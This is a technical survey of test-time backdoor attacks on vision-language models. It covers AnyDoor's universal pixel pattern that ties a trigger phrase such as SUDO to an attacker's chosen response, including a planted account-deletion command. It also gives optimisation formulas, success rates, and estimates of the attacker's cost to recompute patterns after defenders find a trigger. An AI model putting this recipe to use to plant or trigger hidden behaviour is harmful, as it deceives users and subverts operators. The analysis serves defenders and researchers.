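# Defending multimodal models when an attacker can replace a discovered trigger

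## The attack, the people involved and what it means to find the trigger

A test-time backdoor is an attack on a multimodal model, which takes images or sound together with text and answers in text or actions. The attacker adds one fixed pattern of pixel changes to the images the model receives. The model answers normally until a particular phrase or topic, the trigger, appears in the prompt, and then it gives a response the attacker chose in advance, the target response. The attack doesn't change the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack as AnyDoor in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. They also pointed out that if defenders discover the trigger, the attacker can calculate a new pattern for a different one, a step called recomputation.

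Lu and colleagues imagine the attack on an assistant with a camera. Someone sticks a patterned, mostly transparent film over the lens, so that every frame carries the same faint marks. The assistant still gives sensible answers when people ask what is on the table. But when a question contains the word SUDO, it gives the planted response, whatever the camera is pointing at. They call these demonstrations "primarily conceptual". Their measurements come from digital images, and a real film runs into optical limits.

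### From pixels to an answer

A typical vision-language model has three parts, which *FreqDoor* (2026), a paper on backdoors in such models, lists as a visual encoder, a projector and a language-model backbone. The encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors. The projector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes picture and question together and writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the notation of Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $t$ about an image $x$ is

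$$p(y \mid t, x) = \prod_{l} p(y_l \mid t, y_{<l}, x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. The image appears in every factor, so a change to the image shifts the odds of every word.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which can be changed slightly. An attacker who knows the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number makes the target response more likely, and how strongly. The attacker adjusts all the pixels accordingly, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, so an attacker working on text has to swap whole tokens. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, noting that gradient methods apply directly to images, while text is discrete and must still make sense after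 it is altered.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares attacks on a text model's input tokens with attacks on its activations, the vectors into which the model converts those tokens. In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker who could replace input tokens needed about 8 of them to determine one token of output. An attacker who could set the activations directly needed only about one twenty-fourth of a single token's activations. Most of that difference arises because activations give the attacker more bits to control. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys about 16 bits, while setting one token's activations, which are 512 sixteen-bit numbers, conveys 8,192. Per bit the attacker controlled, the two attacks' strengths were within a factor of two of each other.

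Fort expected images to leave multimodal models highly vulnerable because many of these models take images in as activations. His experiments did not use images, however. A real attacker has to work through the encoder and can change the pixels only within a limit, so the roughly two-hundredfold gap can't be used as an estimate for images. It does support Lu and colleagues' choice to plant the behaviour through pixels, which have the capacity to carry it, and to trigger it with words. Anyone can say a phrase at the right moment, while getting a robot to photograph a special patch on cue is much harder.

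### One pattern for many images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that makes a model give a wrong output (an untargeted attack) or an output the attacker picked (a targeted attack). The perturbation budget limits this change. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write it as $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $p$ determines how to measure its size. With $p = \infty$, a common choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Schlarmann and Hein allowed changes of up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget can also restrict changes to part of the image, such as a frame around it.

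The early methods solved a fresh optimisation problem for each picture, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) recount in their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. That would be useless on a lens, where the scene keeps changing. The film needs a universal perturbation, one fixed change that has its effect on many different images, and the idea comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a preprint that reached formal publication in 2017, asked for a single $\delta$ within the budget such that

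$$P_x\big(k(x+\delta) \neq k(x)\big) \ge r,$$

where $k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$ and $r$ is the share of natural images whose label the attacker wants to change.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' procedure cycles through a set of sample images. When the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the procedure finds the smallest extra push that moves the image across the boundary to another label, adds that push to the pattern, and pulls the result back inside the budget. On six image classifiers, patterns computed from 10,000 images changed the label of 78 to 94 per cent of images not used to compute them. For GoogLeNet, 500 sample images were enough to change the label of more than 30 per cent. The patterns also worked across networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53 per cent of labels on each of the other five. The researchers explain this by the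 geometry of the boundaries, which run in correlated directions near different images, so a single push can cross many of them.

A test-time backdoor has to do more than cause a wrong label. It must make the model output one chosen sentence when the trigger phrase is present and give its usual answers when the phrase is absent.

### When the harm is set up and when it goes off

Lu and colleagues sort attacks by when the attacker sets up the harm and when something activates it.

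| Attack | What the attacker changes | Set-up | Activation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trained into the model | Training data or weights | Before or during training | In use, when the trigger appears | Altered |
| Ordinary adversarial image | The input image | In use | At the same moment | Untouched |
| Test-time backdoor | The input image, or the camera | In use | Later, when the trigger appears in the prompt | Untouched |

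The attack is hard to notice because its effect is delayed. According to Schlarmann and Hein, earlier adversarial images either produce the target response on unrelated prompts too, which makes users suspicious, or work only if the user types a specific prompt right after uploading the image. In a chat, the image usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, so a later prompt can still trigger a test-time backdoor. In Schlarmann and Hein's experiments, the backdoor still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns.

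The last column matters most once a defender starts looking for the trigger. A backdoor in the weights can be found and repaired. NIST lists methods that reconstruct the trigger from the model, and others that repair the model by pruning, retraining or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that picks out one of the trigger phrase's tokens without running the model, although an attacker who trained against the statistic could defeat it. In the assistant with the film on its lens, these methods have nothing to find or repair, because the model is clean. A defender who saw SUDO set off strange behaviour might well conclude that someone had poisoned the model, and retrain it. The film could still work afterwards, since Schlarmann and Hein found that their perturbed images kept their effect on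 fine-tuned variants of the models they had attacked.

An attack can fit more than one row. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, places AnyDoor among attacks made while a model is in use. It also covers AdvTrojan, a hybrid that needs both a poisoned model and a perturbed input.

### Who does what

The attack on the camera assistant requires somebody to fit the film and somebody to say the phrase. In the version that Lu and colleagues drew, only a malicious user says the phrase, so the same person could do both.

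In Schlarmann and Hein's scenario, the attacker plants the attack and the victim triggers it. The attacker posts a perturbed picture on social media or a stock-photo site and does nothing more. A member of the public downloads it, shows it to a chatbot, asks where the place is, chats about other things, and at some point asks which stock to buy. That question is the trigger, and the chatbot responds with the planted recommendation, GameStop. The attack needs no secret word, only a topic that some users are bound to raise.

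*VisInject* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls only the image's pixels, while the user asks something harmless such as "describe this image". The attack has no trigger, so it belongs in the table's middle row, but its scenarios are a fair guide to how a malicious image can reach a model. A user can upload it to a hosted assistant, an AI agent can read it in a screenshot of a live web page, or a tool can retrieve it and feed it back into later turns of a conversation.

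Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. White-box access means knowing the weights, which lets the attacker compute gradients; NIST's definition also includes knowing the training data. Lu and colleagues and Schlarmann and Hein computed their perturbations this way on open models. Against a closed model, the attacker can compute the perturbation on an open surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. The attacker in *VisInject* has two to four surrogate models.

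Partial access lies in between and may be common in practice, since builders of multimodal systems often combine open components with proprietary ones, as Jain and colleagues note. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports effective attacks on several open models using gradients from the vision encoder alone, which takes much less computation than going through the whole model. Those attacks changed the model's description of an image, which is simpler than planting a response to a phrase.

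The film itself has a partial precedent. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and put it over a real lens. Across five pairs of object classes, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label 52 per cent of the time on average, and its accuracy fell to 27 per cent. But a dot on a lens is out of focus and appears as a translucent blur, so it can't reproduce the fine patterns typical of digital attacks. Li and colleagues could choose only the positions of up to ten dots and their colours, from a palette of ten, while a digital attacker can change all 150,528 colour values in the image. *AdvRain* (2023), which imitates raindrops on the lens, has the same constraint.

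*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) shows that carefully shaped light on a real scene degrades the performance of vision-language models. None of these three experiments planted a response triggered by a phrase. It is reasonable to extrapolate from the digital results to a film that does this, but the film might fail for lack of fine detail.

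### What a defender can find

If the operators of the camera assistant notice that something is wrong, they may have found the phrase, the target response, the perturbation or the route by which it arrived. Finding one of these may not reveal the others.

Of the attack's parts, the trigger phrase is the most likely to show up in a log, because every bad answer follows a question containing SUDO. The operators can block that word the same day, but they will still know nothing about the film. If they notice the target response instead, they can search outgoing answers for it. Schlarmann and Hein score their own attack similarly, by checking the model's output for wording such as "Motorola Moto G56". Both measures depend on choices that the attacker can change. As Lu and colleagues observe, the optimised pattern depends on the trigger and the target response together, and the attacker can make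 a new pattern for a new pair.

Finding the perturbation seems to give the operators more options, but the attacker may be able to compute a new one that still works. The operators might compare frames from different rooms, see the same faint marks in all of them, and then subtract the marks, screen for them or train the model to ignore them. In 2016 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different pattern each time they shuffled their sample images, with hardly any overlap between patterns (normalised inner products of at most 0.1, where identical patterns would score 1). They also fine-tuned a classifier on images carrying ten known patterns, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The new pattern changed 76.2 per cent of labels, down from 93.7 per cent before the retraining. Those classifiers are a decade old, and the figure may not carry over to multimodal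 models, but it shows that knowing a collection of patterns can give little protection against a new one.

Finding the route by which a trigger reaches the model is a different kind of discovery from finding the trigger itself. If the trigger is a film on a camera lens and the operator peels it off, the attacker can compute a new pattern, but somebody has to get back into the room to apply it. Finding the route helps far less when the trigger is a picture on a stock-photo site, because the attacker can upload a replacement as easily as the original.

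If an attacker can start again, the value of each discovery depends on whether they still have a model to compute on, a way to get images to the target, and enough time and computing power for another run.

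## How one perturbation ties a phrase to a response

To replace a discovered phrase, an attacker has to repeat the calculation that Lu and colleagues describe in the AnyDoor paper. The attacker supplies a trigger, a target response and a few dozen pictures with questions about them, and the calculation returns one pattern of pixels.

### Two conditions and a loss with two terms

Take the assistant with the film on its lens. Let $x$ be a picture of a table and $t$ the question "What is on the table?". $M(x,t)$ is the model's answer, and $A(x)$ is the same picture with the pattern applied. $T(t)$ is the question with the trigger added, by default the word SUDO, and $y^*$ is the target response. The attacker wants a pattern that satisfies two conditions for every picture and question:

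$$M(A(x), t) = M(x, t), \qquad M(A(x), T(t)) = y^*.$$

The first condition is for ordinary questions, the second for questions that contain the trigger.

Nobody can check every picture and question, so the attacker takes a sample of $K$ pairs and looks for the pattern that minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\, w_1\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(A(x_k), T(t_k));\, y^*\big) + w_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(A(x_k), t_k);\, M(x_k, t_k)\big)\Big].$$

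Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answer written after the semicolon. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability $p(y \mid t, x)$ of that answer's tokens. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each condition counts, and both are 1 by default.

The trigger and the target response appear only in the first term. The second term contains ordinary questions and the clean model's answers to them, which the attacker gets by running the model. Nobody has to write correct answers, and if the clean model is wrong about the table, the pattern should preserve the mistake. An attacker whose phrase has become known puts a new phrase into $T$, or replaces $y^*$ with a new sentence, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

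With the first term alone, a pattern that produced the target response to every question would score perfectly, but users would notice at once. Schlarmann and Hein tested how much the second term matters, using a similar two-part objective whose second part they call benign anchoring. They attacked the open model Qwen3-VL and counted a success only if the target response appeared on the trigger topic and nowhere earlier in the conversation. Without anchoring, the target response leaked into unrelated turns, and the attack failed almost completely beyond the first turn. Anchoring substantially reduced the leakage. To make the attack last through a long chat, they also had to vary the conversation length during optimisation.

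### Finding the pattern

Lu and colleagues minimise the loss by following its gradient step by step, with a method called projected gradient descent. Each step changes every pixel value by the same small amount, and the attacker then pulls any value that has left the perturbation budget back to its edge, which is the "projected" part. If $\delta_i$ is the pattern after $i$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the pull back into the budget, one step is

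$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\text{loss})\big).$$

An older method takes a single large step. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains that projected gradient descent finds much stronger perturbations by taking many small steps, and that it has become the standard attack for testing defences.

AnyDoor runs 500 of these steps. In each one, the attacker draws some of the sample pairs and asks the model each question twice about the same patterned picture, once with the trigger and once without. The weighted sum of the two losses gives one gradient for the shared pattern. Pixel changes that help with one picture but hurt with the others tend to cancel out, leaving changes that help with most of them, which is why the pattern also works on pictures outside the sample.

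Two refinements make the steps steadier. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced the first, momentum, to adversarial attacks. Each step follows a running total of earlier gradients, so one odd batch of pictures can't reverse the search. Long, Zhang and colleagues introduced the second in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (2022) to make perturbations that also work on models the attacker can't see. They add random noise to the picture, convert it into frequency components (from broad shapes to fine detail), strengthen or weaken each component at random, and convert the result back. Averaging the gradient over several such copies gives a more stable direction. Lu and colleagues use the same settings as Long and colleagues, with 20 copies per step and components scaled by factors from 0.5 to 1.5.

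A search like this can end at many different perturbations, which matters to a defender who has found one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, so almost every run produced an attack of about the same strength, but the perturbations differed, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. These were small classifiers for handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and each perturbation had to fool the classifier on only one image. AnyDoor's task is much harder, and its results vary more from run to run.

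### Whole image, corners or border

Most of the AnyDoor experiments attack LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from the CLIP image encoder, a two-layer projector network and the Vicuna language model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). They trained it using only public data, in about a day on eight A100 chips. The encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, and sail-sg's *AnyDoor*, the attack paper's code repository, uses the same size.

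Lu and colleagues tried three ways of placing the pattern. The whole-image version (their "pixel attack") can change every pixel, but no value by more than 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. That limit is about an eighth of the full range and four times what Schlarmann and Hein allowed. The corner version puts a square patch, by default 32 pixels wide, in each corner. The border version puts a frame of noise, by default six pixels wide, around the picture. The corner and border versions limit which pixels can change, but not by how much.

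On a 336-pixel picture, the six-pixel border covers 7,920 pixels, or 7.0 per cent, and the four default patches cover 3.6 per cent. Both leave the centre of the picture clear, but a viewer can see them. Lu and colleagues note that the noise becomes more noticeable in all three versions as the budget grows. Their illustrations of the camera assistant use the border version. A film with faint marks all over it would be closer to the whole-image version, which was less effective.

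### What the attack achieved

Lu and colleagues tested on three sets of pictures and questions. VQAv2 has ordinary photographs with questions written by people, and SVIT has photographs with reasoning questions written by GPT-4. For the third, they had DALL-E generate pictures from existing captions and GPT-4 write questions about the pictures. In the default case, they optimised the pattern on 40 picture-question pairs and tested it on 200 others. The target response was "I want to destroy the whole world together".

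With the trigger present, they counted how often the model's output matched the target sentence exactly. Without it, they compared the model's answers on patterned and clean pictures using BLEU@4, which measures how many runs of up to four words two texts share and gives identical answers a score of 100.

| Pattern, 40 optimisation pairs | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, changes up to 32/255 | 52.5% / 34.3 | 61.5% / 32.6 | 72.5% / 48.9 |
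| Four corner patches, 32 pixels wide | 3.0% / 60.1 | 65.0% / 33.7 | 85.0% / 50.7 |
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 89.5% / 45.1 | 95.0% / 41.4 | 95.5% / 46.6 |

*Each cell gives exact matches with the trigger, then BLEU@4 without it, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.*

The border did best on all three sets. On VQAv2 it produced the exact target sentence for 179 of 200 unseen questions, each about an unseen picture. This may be because the attacker can set a border pixel to any colour, while a whole-image pattern is added to the scene underneath and can change each pixel value only by a limited amount. Doubling that limit to 64 raised the whole-image pattern's success on VQAv2 from 52.5 to 77.0 per cent, still below the border's rate.

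More sample pairs helped on VQAv2. The six-pixel border reached 89.5 per cent with 40 pairs, 98.5 per cent with 160 and 96.5 per cent with 200. Using 200 pairs also kept ordinary answers closest to the originals, with a BLEU@4 of 56.0. Because there were 200 test questions, chance can move a figure near 90 per cent by about four points either way, so the drop from 98.5 to 96.5 means little, but the rise from 89.5 to 98.5 is probably real.

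Other swings in success rate are too large to attribute to the test questions. Corner patches 48 pixels wide worked on 96.0 per cent of SVIT questions when Lu and colleagues optimised them on 40 pairs, but on only 70.0 per cent with 80 pairs. On the DALL-E set, the border's success rate fell from 99.0 per cent with 160 pairs to 86.5 per cent with 200. Larger budgets did not reliably help either. Widening the corner patches from 48 to 56 pixels cut success on VQAv2 from 87.5 to 74.0 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute such results to the need to choose the budget and sample size carefully. Chance variation between runs may also contribute, since they report a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

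An attacker who has the model's weights can work around this unevenness by testing each pattern on a private copy before using it. Schlarmann and Hein similarly note that an attacker can produce several perturbed pictures and release only those that work. The defender therefore faces the best of several patterns, and average performance understates the danger. Each discarded pattern requires another full run of computation.

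Lu and colleagues also put the border on frames from a video, to imitate a camera filming a changing scene. The attack worked in the examples they show, but they give no success rate for the video frames.

A larger language model gave little protection. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the border again produced the target for 89.5 per cent of VQAv2 questions, though BLEU@4 on ordinary questions fell from 45.1 to 36.0. The whole-image pattern's success rate fell more, from 56.5 to 45.0 per cent at a limit of 48.

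The three other models were InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The first two tend to answer VQAv2 questions in about a word, and Lu and colleagues shortened their target output to an "error code". InstructBLIP was the easier of the two to attack. On MiniGPT-4, the attack succeeded on only 43.0 per cent of questions, and ordinary answers scored a BLEU@4 of only 12.5. A defender would have a fair chance of noticing such a large change in ordinary answers.

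### Ordinary answers drift

The first condition requires identical answers, and AnyDoor never achieves that. A BLEU@4 of 45.1 means that the answers on patterned pictures share much, but not all, of their wording with the clean answers. The score can't distinguish a harmless rephrasing from an error. For example, "There is a laptop on the table" and "A laptop sits on the desk" share few word sequences, though either would satisfy the person who asked.

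Some of the drift probably has nothing to do with the backdoor. The small corner patches on VQAv2 produced the target only 3.0 per cent of the time, yet ordinary answers still scored only 60.1. A pattern that almost never produces the target can therefore change a lot of wording, so the successful border's score of 45.1 looks less bad when compared with 60.1 instead of 100. A frame of random noise would have been a better comparison, but the results tables do not include one. *VisInject* is built around the same distinction and gives separate scores for how far an adversarial picture disturbs the model's answers and whether it plants the attacker's phrase.

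The weights gave an attacker poor control over the trade-off between a reliable trigger and good ordinary answers. Doubling $w_1$, the weight on the target response, raised success on VQAv2 from 89.5 to 92.5 per cent and cut BLEU@4 to 33.2, as expected. Doubling $w_2$, the weight on ordinary answers, should have had the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues write that it improved ordinary answers, but in their own results BLEU@4 fell from 45.1 to 39.4 on VQAv2 and slightly on the other two sets. On the DALL-E set, doubling $w_1$ made the attack weaker and the ordinary answers better. Drawing the weights at random during the optimisation worked about as well as any other setting, with 93.0 per cent success and a BLEU@4 of 46.8 on VQAv2.

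BLEU@4 doesn't measure whether a user would notice the drift, but Schlarmann and Hein studied a similar question with human participants. They showed four people 28 ordinary replies, drawn only from conversations in which their attack had succeeded, and the participants judged the replies helpful and appropriate in 95.2 per cent of cases. The study was small and tested a different attack, with fainter perturbations and newer models, but it suggests that changed wording need not arouse suspicion. Larger changes would be harder to pass off as normal, such as those in one test where AnyDoor's trigger could appear anywhere in the question and its BLEU@4 on SVIT fell to 7.8.

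### Leaks, misses and commands

Lu and colleagues show an example of each way the attack can fail. The model may answer normally when the question contains the trigger, or produce the target sentence when it doesn't. The second failure is worse for the attacker. If the camera assistant says it wants to destroy the world when asked about a mug, its operators learn the target response and have reason to suspect the input, even though no trigger appears in the log. A few such responses among 200 answers would barely change an average BLEU@4 score, and the AnyDoor tables don't list them separately. Schlarmann and Hein effectively count them, because they treat a whole conversation as a failure if even one target keyword appears in an earlier turn.

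The attack's most serious limit is that it often fails to make the model output a command that software will carry out. Such a command would breach security, which is worse than the embarrassment of a rude sentence. Lu and colleagues tested a function call, the structured text with which a model operates other programs, that would delete the administrator's account. With the six-pixel border and the trigger SUDO, the model produced the call exactly for 46.5 per cent of VQAv2 questions, but never in 200 attempts each on SVIT and the DALL-E set. The same border had produced the default sentence for at least 95 per cent of questions on both of those sets.

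Lu and colleagues blame the 500-step limit and suggest running more steps. This is plausible because a function call consists of brackets, quotation marks and field names that a model would hardly ever write in reply to a question about a photograph, and one wrong character breaks it. The complete failures also left ordinary answers relatively intact, with BLEU@4 of 52.2 and 57.9, which fits a search that had barely started to move the model towards the target. However, they don't report a longer run to confirm the explanation.

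*AgentHijack* (2026) later targeted commands directly by attacking computer-use agents, which read screenshots and write commands to operate a computer. The attacker optimises one patch, in a fixed place on a web page, over many screenshots and several wordings of the prompt. The loss counts only the command's tokens, because the agent's software needs only a fragment it can interpret. At 700 by 500 pixels, the patch has about three times as many pixels as LLaVA-1.5's entire input, and the attacker computes it separately for each model, with access to that model. The zero result from a six-pixel border after 500 steps is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe from planted commands.

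### Results from 2024, and what newer models add

AnyDoor's figures show that a single fixed pattern can make a model's response depend on a phrase, across pictures and questions the attacker never saw. All of the figures date from February 2024 and describe models released in 2023, which newer ones have since superseded. The 89.5 per cent success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is therefore not an estimate of the rate on an assistant in use today.

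In February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein reported attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 2,000 optimisation steps. They had at least some successes for every model and every target they tried, including a recommendation for a car that doesn't exist. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. So the two-part objective still works on newer models, with a much smaller pixel budget than AnyDoor's.

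They computed a separate perturbation for each picture, so their patterns are not universal. The evidence for the film on the lens still comes from AnyDoor's experiments on 2023 models.

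## What it costs the attacker to change the trigger

Suppose the operators of the camera assistant have found SUDO in their logs and blocked it. To continue with another phrase, the attacker has to compute a new pattern and get it in front of the camera. Each new phrase takes more processor time. The attacker also needs access to a model, but usually has to obtain it only once, because the weights that produced the first pattern will also produce the next. Getting the pattern in front of the camera may take almost no effort or be the hardest part of the attack, depending on the route.

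Lu and colleagues write that AnyDoor "can quickly modify the trigger prompts or harmful effects" after defenders have identified the triggers. They give no running time to support "quickly", and they did not test what happens when a defender finds a phrase and the attacker replaces it. But they describe the procedure in enough detail for a reader to estimate the computation. They also computed patterns for a range of phrases, which is in effect replacing the trigger repeatedly with no defender involved.

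### Counting the passes

The natural unit of work is a forward-and-backward pass, meaning one run of the model on a picture and a question and one run back through it for the gradient. AnyDoor's default setting has 40 picture-question pairs, two loss terms and 500 steps. An attacker who uses all 40 pairs at every step therefore needs

$$40 \times 2 \times 500 = 40{,}000$$

passes. The published algorithm draws a batch from the 40 pairs at each step, so the real number may be lower. With batches of eight, for example, it would be 8,000. The frequency-domain averaging pushes the other way, since it calls for 20 altered copies of each picture. With all 40 pairs in use, that makes 800,000 passes.

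The attacker can reuse a little of the work from the first attack. The pictures and questions can stay the same, and so can the clean model's answers, which don't depend on the trigger. The attacker still has to compute both loss terms again at every step, because a new pattern can disturb ordinary answers in new ways.

*VisInject* gives timings for a similar attack, which can be used to convert passes into hours. Its first stage optimises a single image until a group of open models gives a chosen phrase in reply to any of 60 ordinary questions. This takes 2,000 steps, with one pass per model per step. On one H200, a data-centre GPU, a run took about 7 minutes with two models and 19 minutes with four, or 0.10 to 0.14 seconds per pass. At that pace, 40,000 passes would take 70 to 95 minutes and 800,000 would take 23 to 32 hours.

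The models in that experiment have between one and three billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 has at least seven billion and would be a few times slower, though processing many pictures together would recover some of that time. As a rough estimate, making a replacement with AnyDoor's recipe probably takes between an hour and a few days on one such GPU, and a harder target response that needed more steps would take longer. Memory is less of a problem, since the groups of models in *VisInject* needed 11 to 19 gigabytes, which a high-end gaming card can hold.

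The hour or day needed to compute a new pattern is short compared with retraining a model but long compared with adding a word to a blocklist. The attacker can avoid this wait by computing patterns for several phrases in advance. After a discovery, the only delay is then the time it takes to deliver the next pattern.

### Whether the next phrase works as well

AnyDoor's experiments with other phrases and target responses give some idea of how often a replacement works. All the patterns below are six-pixel borders, and the figures are the share of 200 test questions that produced the exact target response.

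| Trigger and target response | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDO with the default sentence | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| "TTBA start!" with the default sentence | 95.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Three punctuation marks with the default sentence | 70.5% | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| SUDO with "Go to hell!" | 90.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Ten random pairs, average | 65.1% | 89.3% | 90.6% |

For the last row, Lu and colleagues drew ten triggers and ten target responses at random from prepared lists. The triggers include ordinary words, nonsense words and strings of symbols. About half of the target responses they list are insults, threats or bad advice, and the rest are fragments of code. The average success rate was 24 points below the default pair's on VQAv2 and about 5 points below it on the other two datasets.

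The 65.1 per cent average is not broken down by pattern, so it could describe quite different situations. If every pattern works on about two questions in three, a malicious user whose first question fails can simply ask another. If six or seven patterns nearly always work and the rest hardly ever do, asking again won't help, and the attacker has to discard the bad patterns and compute more. On the DALL-E set, the average over ten pairs is 90.6 per cent. A single complete failure would have limited it to 90.0, so no pair failed completely, even though the longer function call for deleting an account never worked on that set. Either the short code fragments are much easier to plant, or the random draw included few of them.

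Ordinary answers stayed about as close to the originals as with the default pair (an average BLEU@4 of 48.4 on VQAv2, compared with 45.1), so changing the phrase doesn't seem to make the attack more conspicuous.

A random draw probably understates a real attacker's chances, because the attacker doesn't have to use punctuation marks as a trigger and, with access to the weights, can test a pattern before delivering it. On this evidence, replacing the trigger usually works on the 2023 models that Lu and colleagues attacked, though the attacker may waste a few runs.

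### A starting pattern prepared in advance

AnyDoor starts each run from a blank pattern. TarVRoM-Attack (2026) starts from a pattern that the attacker prepares once and reuses for every later target. Each target is a picture rather than a sentence. Without access to a closed model's weights, the attacker computes one universal perturbation meant to make that model describe any photograph as if it were the target picture.

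The preparation uses Reptile, an existing technique for finding a starting point from which later optimisation goes faster. The attacker picks 16 target pictures and runs five steps of the ordinary attack towards each one, always from the current starting pattern $\delta_0$. This gives 16 slightly different patterns $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{16}$. The attacker then moves the starting pattern a small way towards their average:

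$$\delta_0 \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta_0 + \eta\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{b=1}^{16}\delta_b - \delta_0\Big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how far it moves and $\Pi$ is the same pull back into the budget as in AnyDoor. The averaging favours changes that help with many targets, much as AnyDoor's favours changes that help with many pictures. After 125 rounds the starting pattern is ready, and the attacker adapts it to a particular target by running the ordinary attack from there.

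The published tests used 100 target pictures and allowed pixel changes of up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. For each target, the attack optimised a pattern on 20 photographs and then used it on 30 others. A language model scored the similarity between the closed model's captions for the perturbed photograph and the target picture, with a maximum score of 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success.

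| Epochs of adaptation | GPT-4o, prepared / blank | Gemini 2.0, prepared / blank | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prepared / blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.7% / 25.0% | 49.0% / 22.0% | 11.8% / 4.3% |
| 100 | 56.3% / 42.3% | 53.3% / 39.0% | 12.5% / 9.3% |
| 200 | 59.7% / 48.0% | 56.7% / 44.0% | 11.7% / 9.7% |
| 300 | 61.7% / 52.0% | 56.7% / 49.0% | 15.0% / 10.0% |

*Success on photographs that the attack had not used for optimisation. An epoch is one round of updates over the sample photographs.*

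On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time after 50 epochs from the prepared pattern. Starting from a blank pattern, it succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time after 50 epochs and 52.0 per cent after 300. The attacker can therefore use about a sixth as many epochs for each new target without lowering the success rate.

The preparation takes 125 rounds of 16 targets with five steps each, or 10,000 steps, where a step is the same operation as an epoch in the table. It saves about 250 epochs on each later target, so it reduces the total work only after about 40 targets. An attacker who expects to change the phrase three or four times would do more work with the preparation than without it. The same 10,000 steps would be enough to compute 33 complete patterns from scratch, which the attacker could keep in reserve.

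A prepared start makes more sense for an attacker who can't know the targets in advance, or for a group that computes it once and shares it. It also gives a better final pattern. On all three models, the pattern trained from a blank start was still worse after 300 epochs.

These results may overstate how well the method works, because the algorithm as published draws its practice targets from the same pool as the targets it later adapts to. The preparation might help less with a target chosen afterward.

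More importantly for the camera assistant, TarVRoM-Attack changes target pictures and has no trigger phrase. Its pattern acts on every prompt, and its objective has no term to preserve ordinary answers. A shared start might well help AnyDoor too, because half of its loss is the same for every phrase. Testing this would require an experiment with phrases, and the saving could be much smaller than sixfold.

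### Leaving out the language model

An attacker can also reduce the computation in each pass by attacking only the encoder, as in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The encoder is a small part of most models. It holds 18 per cent of the parameters in the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.9 per cent in the 72-billion-parameter version, which uses the same encoder.

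The attacker picks a source picture and a target picture, then adjusts the source until the encoder's outputs for the two are close. On one H100 GPU this took about 100 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. The encoder attack used 13–16 per cent of the card's 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 44–47 per cent for the whole-model attack.

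Most of these 100-second attempts fail. With pixel changes of up to 5 per cent of the full range, the attack made Qwen2.5-VL describe the target picture in 9.2 per cent of cases. An attacker who didn't mind which pair of pictures worked would need about eleven attempts, or 18 minutes, for one success. Success rates for the other models ranged from under 2 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47 per cent for Granite-Vision. Attacks that only had to make the model describe the picture wrongly in some way worked at least 93 per cent of the time on all four models.

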